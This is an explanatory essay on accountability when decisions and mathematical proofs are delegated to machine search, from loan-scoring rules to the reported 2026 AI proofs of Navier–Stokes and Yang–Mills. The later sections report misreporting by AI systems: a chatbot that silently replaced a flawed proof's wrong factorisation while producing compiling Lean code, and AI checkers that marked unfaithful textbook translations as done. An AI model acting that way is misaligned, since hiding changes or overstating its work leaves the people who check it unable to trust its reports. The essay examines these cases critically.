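# Efficiency and accountability when problem-solving is delegated to machine search

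## Machine search, accountability and what can be exchanged between them

In machine search, a computer examines a very large number of candidates to find one that passes a test. The candidates may be possible proofs of a theorem, molecules that might kill a bacterium, or rules for predicting which borrowers will repay. Mathematicians, chemists, doctors, courts, lenders and welfare offices now run such searches, mostly for efficiency, which means more or better results for the same time, money or staff.

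An applicant turned down by a bank clerk can ask why and can take the matter to the clerk's manager. When the answer comes from a search through billions of possible rules, the clerk may have no reason to give, nobody may have looked at this applicant in particular, and the manager may point to the firm that sold the software. People commonly describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and accountability, but whether it is one depends on what the machine searched for, what accountability means, and what the machine replaced.

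### Looking for a solution, fitting a rule

In some machine searches, people can test a proposed solution directly. They can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, or that a molecule kills the bacteria in a dish. How the computer found the solution hardly matters, because the test applies to the solution itself.

Other searches fit a prediction rule to data. The computer searches records of past cases for the rule that best links their recorded features to their known outcomes. People then apply the rule to new cases whose outcomes are unknown. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, an article on algorithms in public administration, describes such programs as learning a mapping from inputs to outputs. A mapping can be right about nine people in ten, but reading the rule will not show whether it is right about a particular person. Paul de Laat (2017),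 in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, points out that the features also differ from the ratings in an ordinary ranking. Diners' ratings of a restaurant's food score the food itself, whereas a history of credit card use is only a sign of whether someone will repay a loan.

Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a job, rent their home or have ever missed a payment. A simple rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. Three options for each of 20 facts give 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. A clerk who tried one rule a second without stopping would need about 110 years to try them all. A computer that tries a million a second would need 58 minutes. But each additional fact triples the number of rules, and with 40 facts the same computer would need about 385,000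 years.

Programs often take shortcuts instead of trying everything. De Laat describes a common one, the decision tree, which repeatedly splits the records on whichever fact best separates the outcomes. The quality of a split is judged by entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of a group of borrowers repaid, the group's entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 for an even mix and 0 when everyone had the same outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 past borrowers repaid, so the entropy is 1. If 45 of the 60 with jobs repaid, but only 5 of the 40 without jobs did, splitting on employment reduces the average entropy, weighted by group size, to about 0.70, a gain of about 0.30. The program calculates this gain for every recorded fact, splits on the best one and repeats the process inside each group.

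Practitioners call the method greedy, de Laat notes, because it takes the best option at each step without guaranteeing the best tree overall. He compares the process more to engineering, which seeks a workable solution, than to a science seeking the unique one. A lender that uses a rule found this way can say that the rule predicts well enough, but usually cannot say that no better or fairer rule existed.

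### Why a wide search needs an independent check

The more candidates a search covers, the more of them will look good by luck. If a program tests 1,000 worthless rules at the 5% level, meaning each has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. If all 3.5 billion rules in the lender's example had been worthless, about 174 million would have passed. A researcher who tests a single hunch at this level runs a modest risk of being misled by luck, but a program that searches widely and reports only the winners will almost always have something to report.

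The remedy is an independent check, which tests a result without requiring anyone to understand how it was found. For fitted rules this usually means fresh data. If the 50 lucky rules go through the same test on new records, two or three should pass, and those will most likely fail on a third set. De Laat describes the everyday version, in which developers keep back a fifth of the records, fit the rule to the rest, and stop when the error on the held-back part starts to rise. Past that point the program is overfitting, or learning accidents in its data that will not recur. Developers who compare several rules divide the records into three parts, one to fit the rules, one to choose among them and one to measure the chosen rule. They need the third part because choosing the best performer is itself a small search, and the winner may have been lucky.

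Held-back records come from the same source as the records used for fitting, and this limits their value as a test when such rules are used to make decisions about people. In de Laat's example, prejudice against women may have led university admissions staff to label some good applicants unfit. A rule that repeats the prejudice will then score well on the held-back records too, because the same staff labelled them. A proof or a molecule can be tested by means outside the search, which is one reason to expect solutions to be easier to trust than rules.

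### Who answers, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Writing about the European Union, he wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency is accountable. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist.

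Scholars had disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get people redress. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, since publishing a document does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Consultation does not meet it either, because it takes place before there is a decision to account for.

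Forums often struggle to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people handle a policy that an organisation's conduct is often a matter of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the organisation liable, blame whoever is at the top, blame every member, or judge each person on their own contribution, which Bovens thinks is morally the most adequate response. Judging each person is also the most laborious, and fitted rules make it more so because some people collected the records, others chose what to predict, others wrote and sold the software, and an official then followed the score. De Laat recalls that in the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned about many hands in computing, and also about people treating bugs as inevitable, people blaming the computer, and software makers refusing to answer for their products.

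Busuioc applies Bovens's definition to public bodies that use algorithms and insists that the actors are still human, namely the firms that supply a system and the officials who buy and use it. This seems right under that definition, as nobody can dismiss or fine a prediction rule. Busuioc adds that government officials mostly use software for advice and then decide themselves. A proper account therefore has to cover both how the software produced its output and what the official did with it.

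### Opacity and its sources

An actor who cannot follow a system will have trouble explaining what it did. A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Suspect AI* (2020), a study of emotion-recognition software, quotes Jenna Burrell's 2016 list of three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment by companies and institutions, the specialist skill needed to read and write code, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". *Data over dialogue* (2025), on medical AI, explains this mismatch as the case where nobody can describe how the system works in terms a human could understand.

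Each source of opacity calls for its own remedy, a principle that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends from single algorithms to the institutions that govern AI. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of skill, but neither can simplify a model with millions of parameters. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* makes the same distinction and calls opacity from complexity inherent to machine learning. That is too strong. Machine learning can also produce a decision tree with five splits, which fits on an index card, and researchers dispute whether accurate prediction requires an opaque model.

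Complexity also makes more than one thing about a model hard to explain. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between experts' inability to say how training data produced a model's parameters and their inability to say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input. A rejected loan applicant cares about the output in her own case, while a regulator may well care more about the training.

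Most discussion of algorithmic opacity focuses on complexity, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think this makes it too easy for decision-makers to avoid responsibility for deliberate secrecy. Companies and agencies defend such secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these fears are sometimes justified, but argue that secrecy also hides bad design and that those requesting it have something to hide. They want disclosure by degrees. For example, a lender could publish its error rates for different groups without revealing its formula, and would then have to explain any lopsided pattern. De Laat, writing nine years earlier, would give full access only to oversight bodies. In Bovens's terms, this gives up less accountability than it seems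 to, because an inspector who can question and penalise counts as a forum, while members of the public who can only download the information do not.

### What judgement adds to calculation

Defenders of machine decisions often reply that human minds are opaque too. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts this but argues that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, if they persist, overturn it. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison with individual minds because institutions rarely leave credit, hiring or admissions to one person. Institutions add rules, written reasons and appeals because individuals are inscrutable and biased. A machine should therefore be compared with an institution whose safeguards work, though how often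 they do is an empirical question.

Those safeguards leave room for judgement, in which a person weighs a particular case, including features and aims that no rule or dataset records. The chapter gives a grim example from an automated assessment of whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field recorded foot problems, and an assessor entered that a certain person had none because the person was an amputee. Anyone reading the file who knew this would have seen that the entry defeated the field's purpose. The chapter uses the case to illustrate software that applies rules written by people, so machine learning was not at fault. But the same problem arises wherever a form fixes in advance what can count, and a fitted rule depends on such a form for every feature it uses.

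People using their judgement can also pursue several aims at once. Admissions staff may weigh achievement, need, character and an unusual life against each other without writing down how much of one makes up for less of another. A program needs a target, such as predicted grades, and whatever the target omits doesn't affect how the program is fitted.

But human judgement varies between people and from one day to the next, and rules that people work out by deliberation can miss their own purpose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance, where authorities ranked veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, for reasons that were hard to recover afterwards. Fitting a rule to data would have forced somebody to name the aim. Human judgement adds something fairly specific, which is that a person can notice what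 the form left out and ask whether it matters, if she has the time to look and the authority to depart from the score.

### What a trade-off claim must state

The claim that efficiency reduces accountability is too vague to check. Anyone making it needs to specify two quantities, such as the number of days a decision takes and the share of refused applicants who receive a reason they could contest, and to identify who bears the loss. A lender that stops giving explanations saves on staff, but calling this a trade-off is somewhat misleading because the loss falls on its applicants.

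Anyone making the claim must also name the alternative, because the choice of alternative can decide the argument. Suppose that out of 100 applications, a clerk judges 80 correctly, a rule that anyone can read gets 88 right, and an opaque model gets 89 right. The opaque model gets nine more right than the clerk but only one more than the readable rule, so its seller has an incentive to compare it with the clerk.

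*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) shows the many ways it can be wrong to infer a conflict between things people value from a trade-off in a model. Let H be all the rules a program could produce, L(h) the error of a rule h on the data, and h* the rule with the lowest error. A rule counts as accurate if L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε, where ε is some small tolerance. Requiring the rule also to be readable, or fair by some statistical measure, restricts the choice to a subset of H. The lowest error in that subset can equal the lowest error in H but cannot be lower. By this definition, requiring readability reduces accuracy only if no readable rule is among the accurate ones. Many rules often predict about equally well but differ greatly in other ways, so nobody should assume a loss of accuracy without checking.

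Even if there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability, Fazelpour argues that it is only a fact about the model, and gives three reasons why the values at stake may not conflict. First, the formal measures may miss what people care about. Accuracy measures how well a model predicts a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real concern. Measures of readability can mislead too. In one study, people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. Second, most of these models advise a person, and a doctor may make better decisions with a slightly worse model whose mistakes she can recognise than with a more accurate one that she misreads. Third, models change over time, and an update that raises a model's average score can still do harm if it introduces errors in cases where users had learned to rely on it.

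The argument shows that a sacrifice in the model need not be a sacrifice in practice. Finding out how often the two differ requires evidence from particular hospitals and offices. Results can also be worse in practice than in the model. In Fazelpour's lending example, a bank approves more loans to a disadvantaged group for the sake of equal treatment, but some of the borrowers default, and their damaged credit records widen the gap that the policy was meant to close. Fazelpour also accepts that real conflicts of value remain. The article comes closest to describing a direct trade of efficiency for accountability when it mentions that letting more people take part in and contest decisions can improve them but can also cause delay.

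Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2021), in *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, examine a different trade-off, between accuracy and efficiency, by which they mean speed. They want this trade-off made public for the sake of accountability. Their main example is the self-driving car, whose sensors and computers need time to agree on what is ahead. Engineers can choose from a range of balances between speed and accuracy, and the authors object that they do so out of public view, as if the choice were a technical detail.

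They propose that computer scientists build tools to expose the setting, and that officials use those tools to assess risk before a system is used and after it does harm. Without such tools, they warn, the burden of proof would fall on individual victims, who are in no position to take on a large manufacturer. American regulators already make comparable choices. The Food and Drug Administration typically wants several phases of clinical trials before it approves a drug, accepting delay for the sake of safety, whereas the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies mostly on recalls.

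In 2018, a self-driving Uber car took more than six seconds to identify a pedestrian from its sensor data, and by then it had hit her. As Cooper and colleagues observe, the car was neither accurate nor fast. The failure did not result from a deliberate trade-off between the two. A company could easily excuse such a failure as a necessary risk of progress, and outsiders could tell a deliberate trade-off from a defect only with a record of the intended balance, which the proposed tools would provide. The proposal does not specify policies, and it depends on tools that researchers had yet to build.

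Exposure has costs of its own. Fazelpour points out that organisations sometimes leave a term such as "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about it can work together and settle cases as they come. A published setting removes that room. For decisions among colleagues this is a fair objection. It carries less weight where the people who bear the loss were never in the room, and for any problem that someone hands to a machine there are five questions worth putting on their behalf:

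1. What did the machine search, solutions or prediction rules, and did anyone check the result independently?
2. What did the search gain, and compared with which alternative?
3. What did people lose, and which people?
4. Who could answer for the result, and to what forum?
5. Who set the terms of the exchange, and did they state them before the search began or only once somebody complained?

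## Mathematical proofs found by machines, from map colouring to Navier–Stokes

People can test a mathematical proof directly, so mathematics looks like the safest place to hand a search to a machine. Since the first famous case, map colouring, however, mathematicians have relied on computers for some of the checking as well as the finding, and they have argued about what a proof is for if nobody reads it.

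### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They argued by contradiction, starting with the smallest map that would need five colours if any map did. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that it could not contain any of them, because if it did, a smaller map would also need five colours. The list had well over a thousand entries, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours on checking them, which nobody could repeat by hand.

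The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had to be convincing, possible in principle to write out in a formal language, and surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the four-colour proof. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician named Simon, so brilliant that his colleagues began to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs, and asked how relying on a computer was different. He answered that people have good reasons to trust computers, but that these reasons come from experience with machines, so the theorem rests partly on the kind of evidence a physicist uses.

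Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his account, Appel and Haken had changed how proofs are checked, but not the concept of proof. Teller's distinction seems right, but the worry about evidence remains, because someone still has to decide which machine to trust. Reading a proof is also useful for more than checking it, because the reader often learns why the theorem is true. Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a general-purpose proof checker to verify the whole argument, including the computer's share. That removed most of the remaining doubt about correctness, but the proof was still too long for anyone to read through and see why the theorem is true.

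### Painting 7,825 numbers red or blue

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for deciding whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

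There are 2^7825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, a figure with 2,356 digits. If every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80 of them) had tested a trillion colourings a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested under 10^110 by now. So the search had to discard many colourings at a time. The triple 3, 4, 5 alone rules out a quarter of them, because all three numbers are red in one eighth of the colourings and blue in another eighth.

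Combining triples rules out more colourings. Suppose 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 are all blue. Then 15 must be red, because of the triple 9, 12, 15, and 20 must be red, because of 12, 16, 20. But then 25 can be neither red, because of 15, 20, 25, nor blue, because of 7, 24, 25. A solver that runs into this contradiction records a new rule, that 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 are never all blue, and so avoids one colouring in 32 from then on. Such programs are called conflict-driven solvers, and they are good at cases that a few facts have already narrowed down.

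To produce such cases, Heule and his co-authors used a second type of program, called a look-ahead solver. It tries colouring a number red and then blue, measures how many other colours each choice forces, and picks a number for which both choices force many. The two choices split the problem into two smaller ones, and the program repeats the process on each. The resulting cases, or "cubes", are independent, so many processors can work at once, each running a conflict-driven solver. With heuristics that the authors designed for this problem, 800 processor cores finished in about two days.

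Anyone given a colouring can check it by going through the triples, but a claim that no colouring exists needs some other evidence. Heule and colleagues supplied a certificate, a list of all the rules their solvers had derived, which was almost 200 terabytes long. A separate and much simpler program checked the list. In the basic kind of step, it supposes that a new rule is false, follows the forced colours, and accepts the rule if they lead to a contradiction, as in the example with 25. The list ends with a contradiction that depends on no assumptions. At 3,000 characters a minute, a person would need about 127,000 years to read the list. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can rebuild the full list and check it.

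This is an independent check in the strict sense, because a sceptic can ignore the solvers, their heuristics and the 800 cores, and need only trust the checking program and the translation of Graham's question into rules about triples. The translation is short enough for a student to verify. The paper states that a problem of such general interest requires a formal proof, and it provides one. The 200-terabyte proof does not explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number, though few people mind this very much for an isolated puzzle.

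### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and engineers use them for aircraft design and weather forecasting. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, as if it had no molecules. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.

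On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on every open prize problem. The agents were copies of an unreleased language model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two requiring a proof that motion stays smooth and two requiring a proof of breakdown. Staff gave these versions to separate groups.

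Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler result, and used another program to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached a proof 88 hours after the start. By then, agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages. This search was much less mechanical than the one for coloured numbers, and people steered it at several points.

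The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. The prize rules allow such a force. The theorem does not settle the case of a fluid with no force on it.

The search took 88 hours to solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but a fairer measure of the time it saved is how much longer the mathematicians behind its approach would have needed, perhaps a few years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces that approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to build singularities by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions. By 2023 they had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, though only with a force too messy for the prize rules. Martin Hairer, a Fields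 medallist, recalled that everyone expected this prize problem to be solved next. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had been working on the same problem using OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

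### Why mathematicians believed it

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, another of OpenAI's models, took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Lean users write definitions, a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. If every step passes, the code compiles. Users can mark an unfinished step with the keyword "sorry", so a complete proof must not contain that keyword, and it must not add extra axioms.

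Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that, because the code compiled, the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. He also said the paper "is not written for humans". It did not indicate which parts mattered and which were routine. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof. This matters more for Navier–Stokes than for coloured numbers because mathematicians wanted the answer partly for what it would teach them. Buckmaster hoped that insight into the problem would yield tools for understanding complicated flows, and in time better models of turbulence. For now, mathematicians have a correct answer without an explanation, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt. Gómez-Serrano thinks that "some serious re-writing" could still make the proof useful.

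Mathematicians had thus believed the paper because of the Lean code. This inference is sound only if the code and the paper contain the same proof.

### A lemma with one derivative too many

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, by Alexander Bastounis, Francesca Circelli and Anders Hansen (2026), begins with a simple algebraic example. The researchers gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned code that compiled, but it had used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. Somebody who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was right.

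Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It deals with a smooth function F of two variables that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The task is to find the function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, and to show that φ cannot be much rougher than F. Mathematicians measure roughness by the size of derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The paper's argument goes like this:

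1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). A larger |k| means finer ripples. The lemma assumes that F averages to zero, so there is no constant term.
2. Taking the rate of change in the fixed direction multiplies each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Finding φ therefore means dividing by that number.
3. The number can be close to zero, and dividing by it can then make a wave much bigger. The paper uses a bound under which the wave grows by a factor of at most about |k|.
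4. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies each wave by up to about |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its own waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Multiplying the three factors gives |k|^m × |k| × |k|^−(m+4) = |k|^−3.
5. Added up over all pairs of whole numbers, |k|^−3 has a finite total. So m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ.

The theorem in the Lean code closest to the paper's bound requires m + 5 derivatives of F. It relies on a supporting result that sums |k|^−4 instead of |k|^−3, and the extra power needs one more derivative. The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's bound, so the code does not prove that bound.

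This mismatch does not appear to mean that the theorem is false. In two dimensions the total is finite for any power steeper than −2, so both arguments seem to work, and a smooth function has derivatives of every order. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the Lean proof, since the code compiled. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They point out that Lean never tested this lemma as printed. They found a larger mismatch in an estimate of the effect of pressure, where the paper and the code use different methods and reach bounds that are hard to compare. They examined only parts of the proof and expect further mismatches.

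A model translating a proof into Lean revises its code until the code compiles, which depends on whether it proves the final theorem, not on whether it follows the original argument. If the original contains a mistake, this process favours a different argument.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution. If both are right, the theorem holds, but the certificate covers only the Lean proof, a mass of code that few people will read. The other proof, which people are struggling to read, still needs ordinary refereeing.

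### The statement has to match too

A mismatch between the informal and formal proofs is less serious than a mismatch between the informal and formal statements. Lean certifies only the statement in the code, so if a translator means to show that there are infinitely many odd numbers but types "prime" instead of "odd", the code can still compile, and Lean will have certified a different theorem. As Quanta Magazine noted at the time of the announcement, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

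Errors of this kind can be harder to spot than a wrong word. Bastounis and colleagues describe a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation, so r does not exist either. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the code compiles.

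From examples like this they derive a theorem that no program can always decide whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. The theorem is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out checking particular ones. Software engineers verify particular programs every day, even though they cannot solve the halting problem. The paper's practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who looked at one of the books, concluded that none of its target statements was accurate, although Meta had counted 56% of them as done.

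### 722 manuscripts and their readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The company produced them by giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

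About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Researchers who search widely and publish the apparent successes will also publish mistakes they haven't detected, much as people who test many worthless prediction rules will find some that succeed by luck. A Lean proof rules out such mistakes if it proves the right statement. The other 58% had no comparable check, and OpenAI warned that some of these results might contain errors.

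OpenAI had to act on the warning within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, and it revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. OpenAI attached a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap, which many human authors don't do. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

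Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, and some to contain serious mistakes. Checking this requires people to read them, and few are able to. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he judged seven relevant and found one with a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even the list of abstracts, at around 40 pages, was overwhelming.

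If each of the 372 problems has one main result, about 216 of those results lack a Lean proof. An expert who spent a week reading each one would need about four years, and no single expert knows all the fields. At three hours each, the computing for the same results takes 27 days. By this rough estimate, reading the proofs takes far longer than finding them, and the work falls to experts OpenAI does not employ.

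The texts also vary in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. His request seems reasonable, because without the failures nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model is good at.

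### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI tried to have its next large result reviewed before publication. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had a 1,147-page proof of existence. It gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross instead of publishing the proof. They called themselves a shepherding committee and wanted to be convinced before releasing anything.

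The committee spent most of its effort checking that the code matched the problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions and statements in Lean corresponded to the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the code, which runs to about a million lines. They withheld the 1,147 pages, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

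Their fourth statement, of 25 November, explains why the checking was worthwhile. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but they also found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it was built on. The Lean code compiled throughout, so no automatic check would have revealed either fault.

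But the secrecy had drawn criticism. Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) records that one critic, the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results, called for immediate publication. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but it conceded that a group should not set the policy it applies. On 25 November it therefore released everything it held, marking the remaining items as unassessed.

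Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes what the proof establishes. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) he quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" arguments unless the solver also establishes properties of the result, such as the mass gap. Such arguments show that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but not much about that limit's properties. According to Woit, OpenAI has proved exactly the sort of existence that the rules exclude. Edward Witten, who wrote the description with the committee member Arthur Jaffe, nevertheless called the proof a "very important milestone", though he expects it to change little in how physicists work. The two opinions are compatible, because a theorem can be new, correct and important without solving half of a prize problem. Checking a proof in Lean does not determine which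 problem the theorem answers.

Woit's complaint about the delay is also reasonable. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he points out that OpenAI's claims were public for a month while the material needed to challenge them was not. A journal would not normally let an author advertise a result while the paper was under review.

### Terms that mathematicians had already written down

In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) listed the values they wanted to protect. They held that a proof should give certainty and explain why its conclusion is true, and that anyone should be able to verify it without proprietary knowledge or equipment. They warned that formalisations could misrepresent the mathematics they translate and that companies were announcing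 results by press release, on market timelines. Among other remedies, they suggested requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-found proofs. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

OpenAI had not agreed to these terms, and nobody could hold it to them. It announced its Navier–Stokes result on its own website, with a paper that specialists could barely read. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people did the proving, solving a problem was a fairly good sign of understanding, because it was hard to prove a deep theorem without understanding a good deal. A search by 10,000 agents can find a proof without anyone gaining that understanding.

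Some mathematicians welcome these results. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, was "thrilled" to see it solved and named Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story. Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who also sits on the Yang–Mills committee, said that the release of the 722 manuscripts opened "a new era". A correct proof does help, because mathematicians can stop trying to refute the statement and look for a better proof, and a poor exposition can be improved. But understanding may not always follow, since the four-colour theorem has had a correct proof since 1976 and still lacks a readable one.

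OpenAI has since made some concessions. It set up the advisory group in September, consulted it about the October release, and promised to pay for workshops on the results. The group can question the company and criticise it in public, as it did over Yang–Mills, but it cannot impose anything. OpenAI also specified that the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues new results. The group therefore has two of the three powers of a forum in Bovens's terms, questioning and judging, but lacks the third, imposing consequences. OpenAI could still face consequences from outside the group. An organisation called the Association for Human Mathematics has urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, which would hurt it because it needs them as readers.

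It is less clear which person is responsible for a result. Alper and colleagues want only human authors to be responsible for correctness, taking the credit for a theorem and the blame for its errors. OpenAI says it will seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, credit for explaining the October physics and computer science results will go to the outside experts who write them up, and those experts must also make sure that earlier researchers are properly credited. This arrangement gives the author's duties to people who neither chose the problems nor ran the search.

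## Antibiotics picked from millions of molecules
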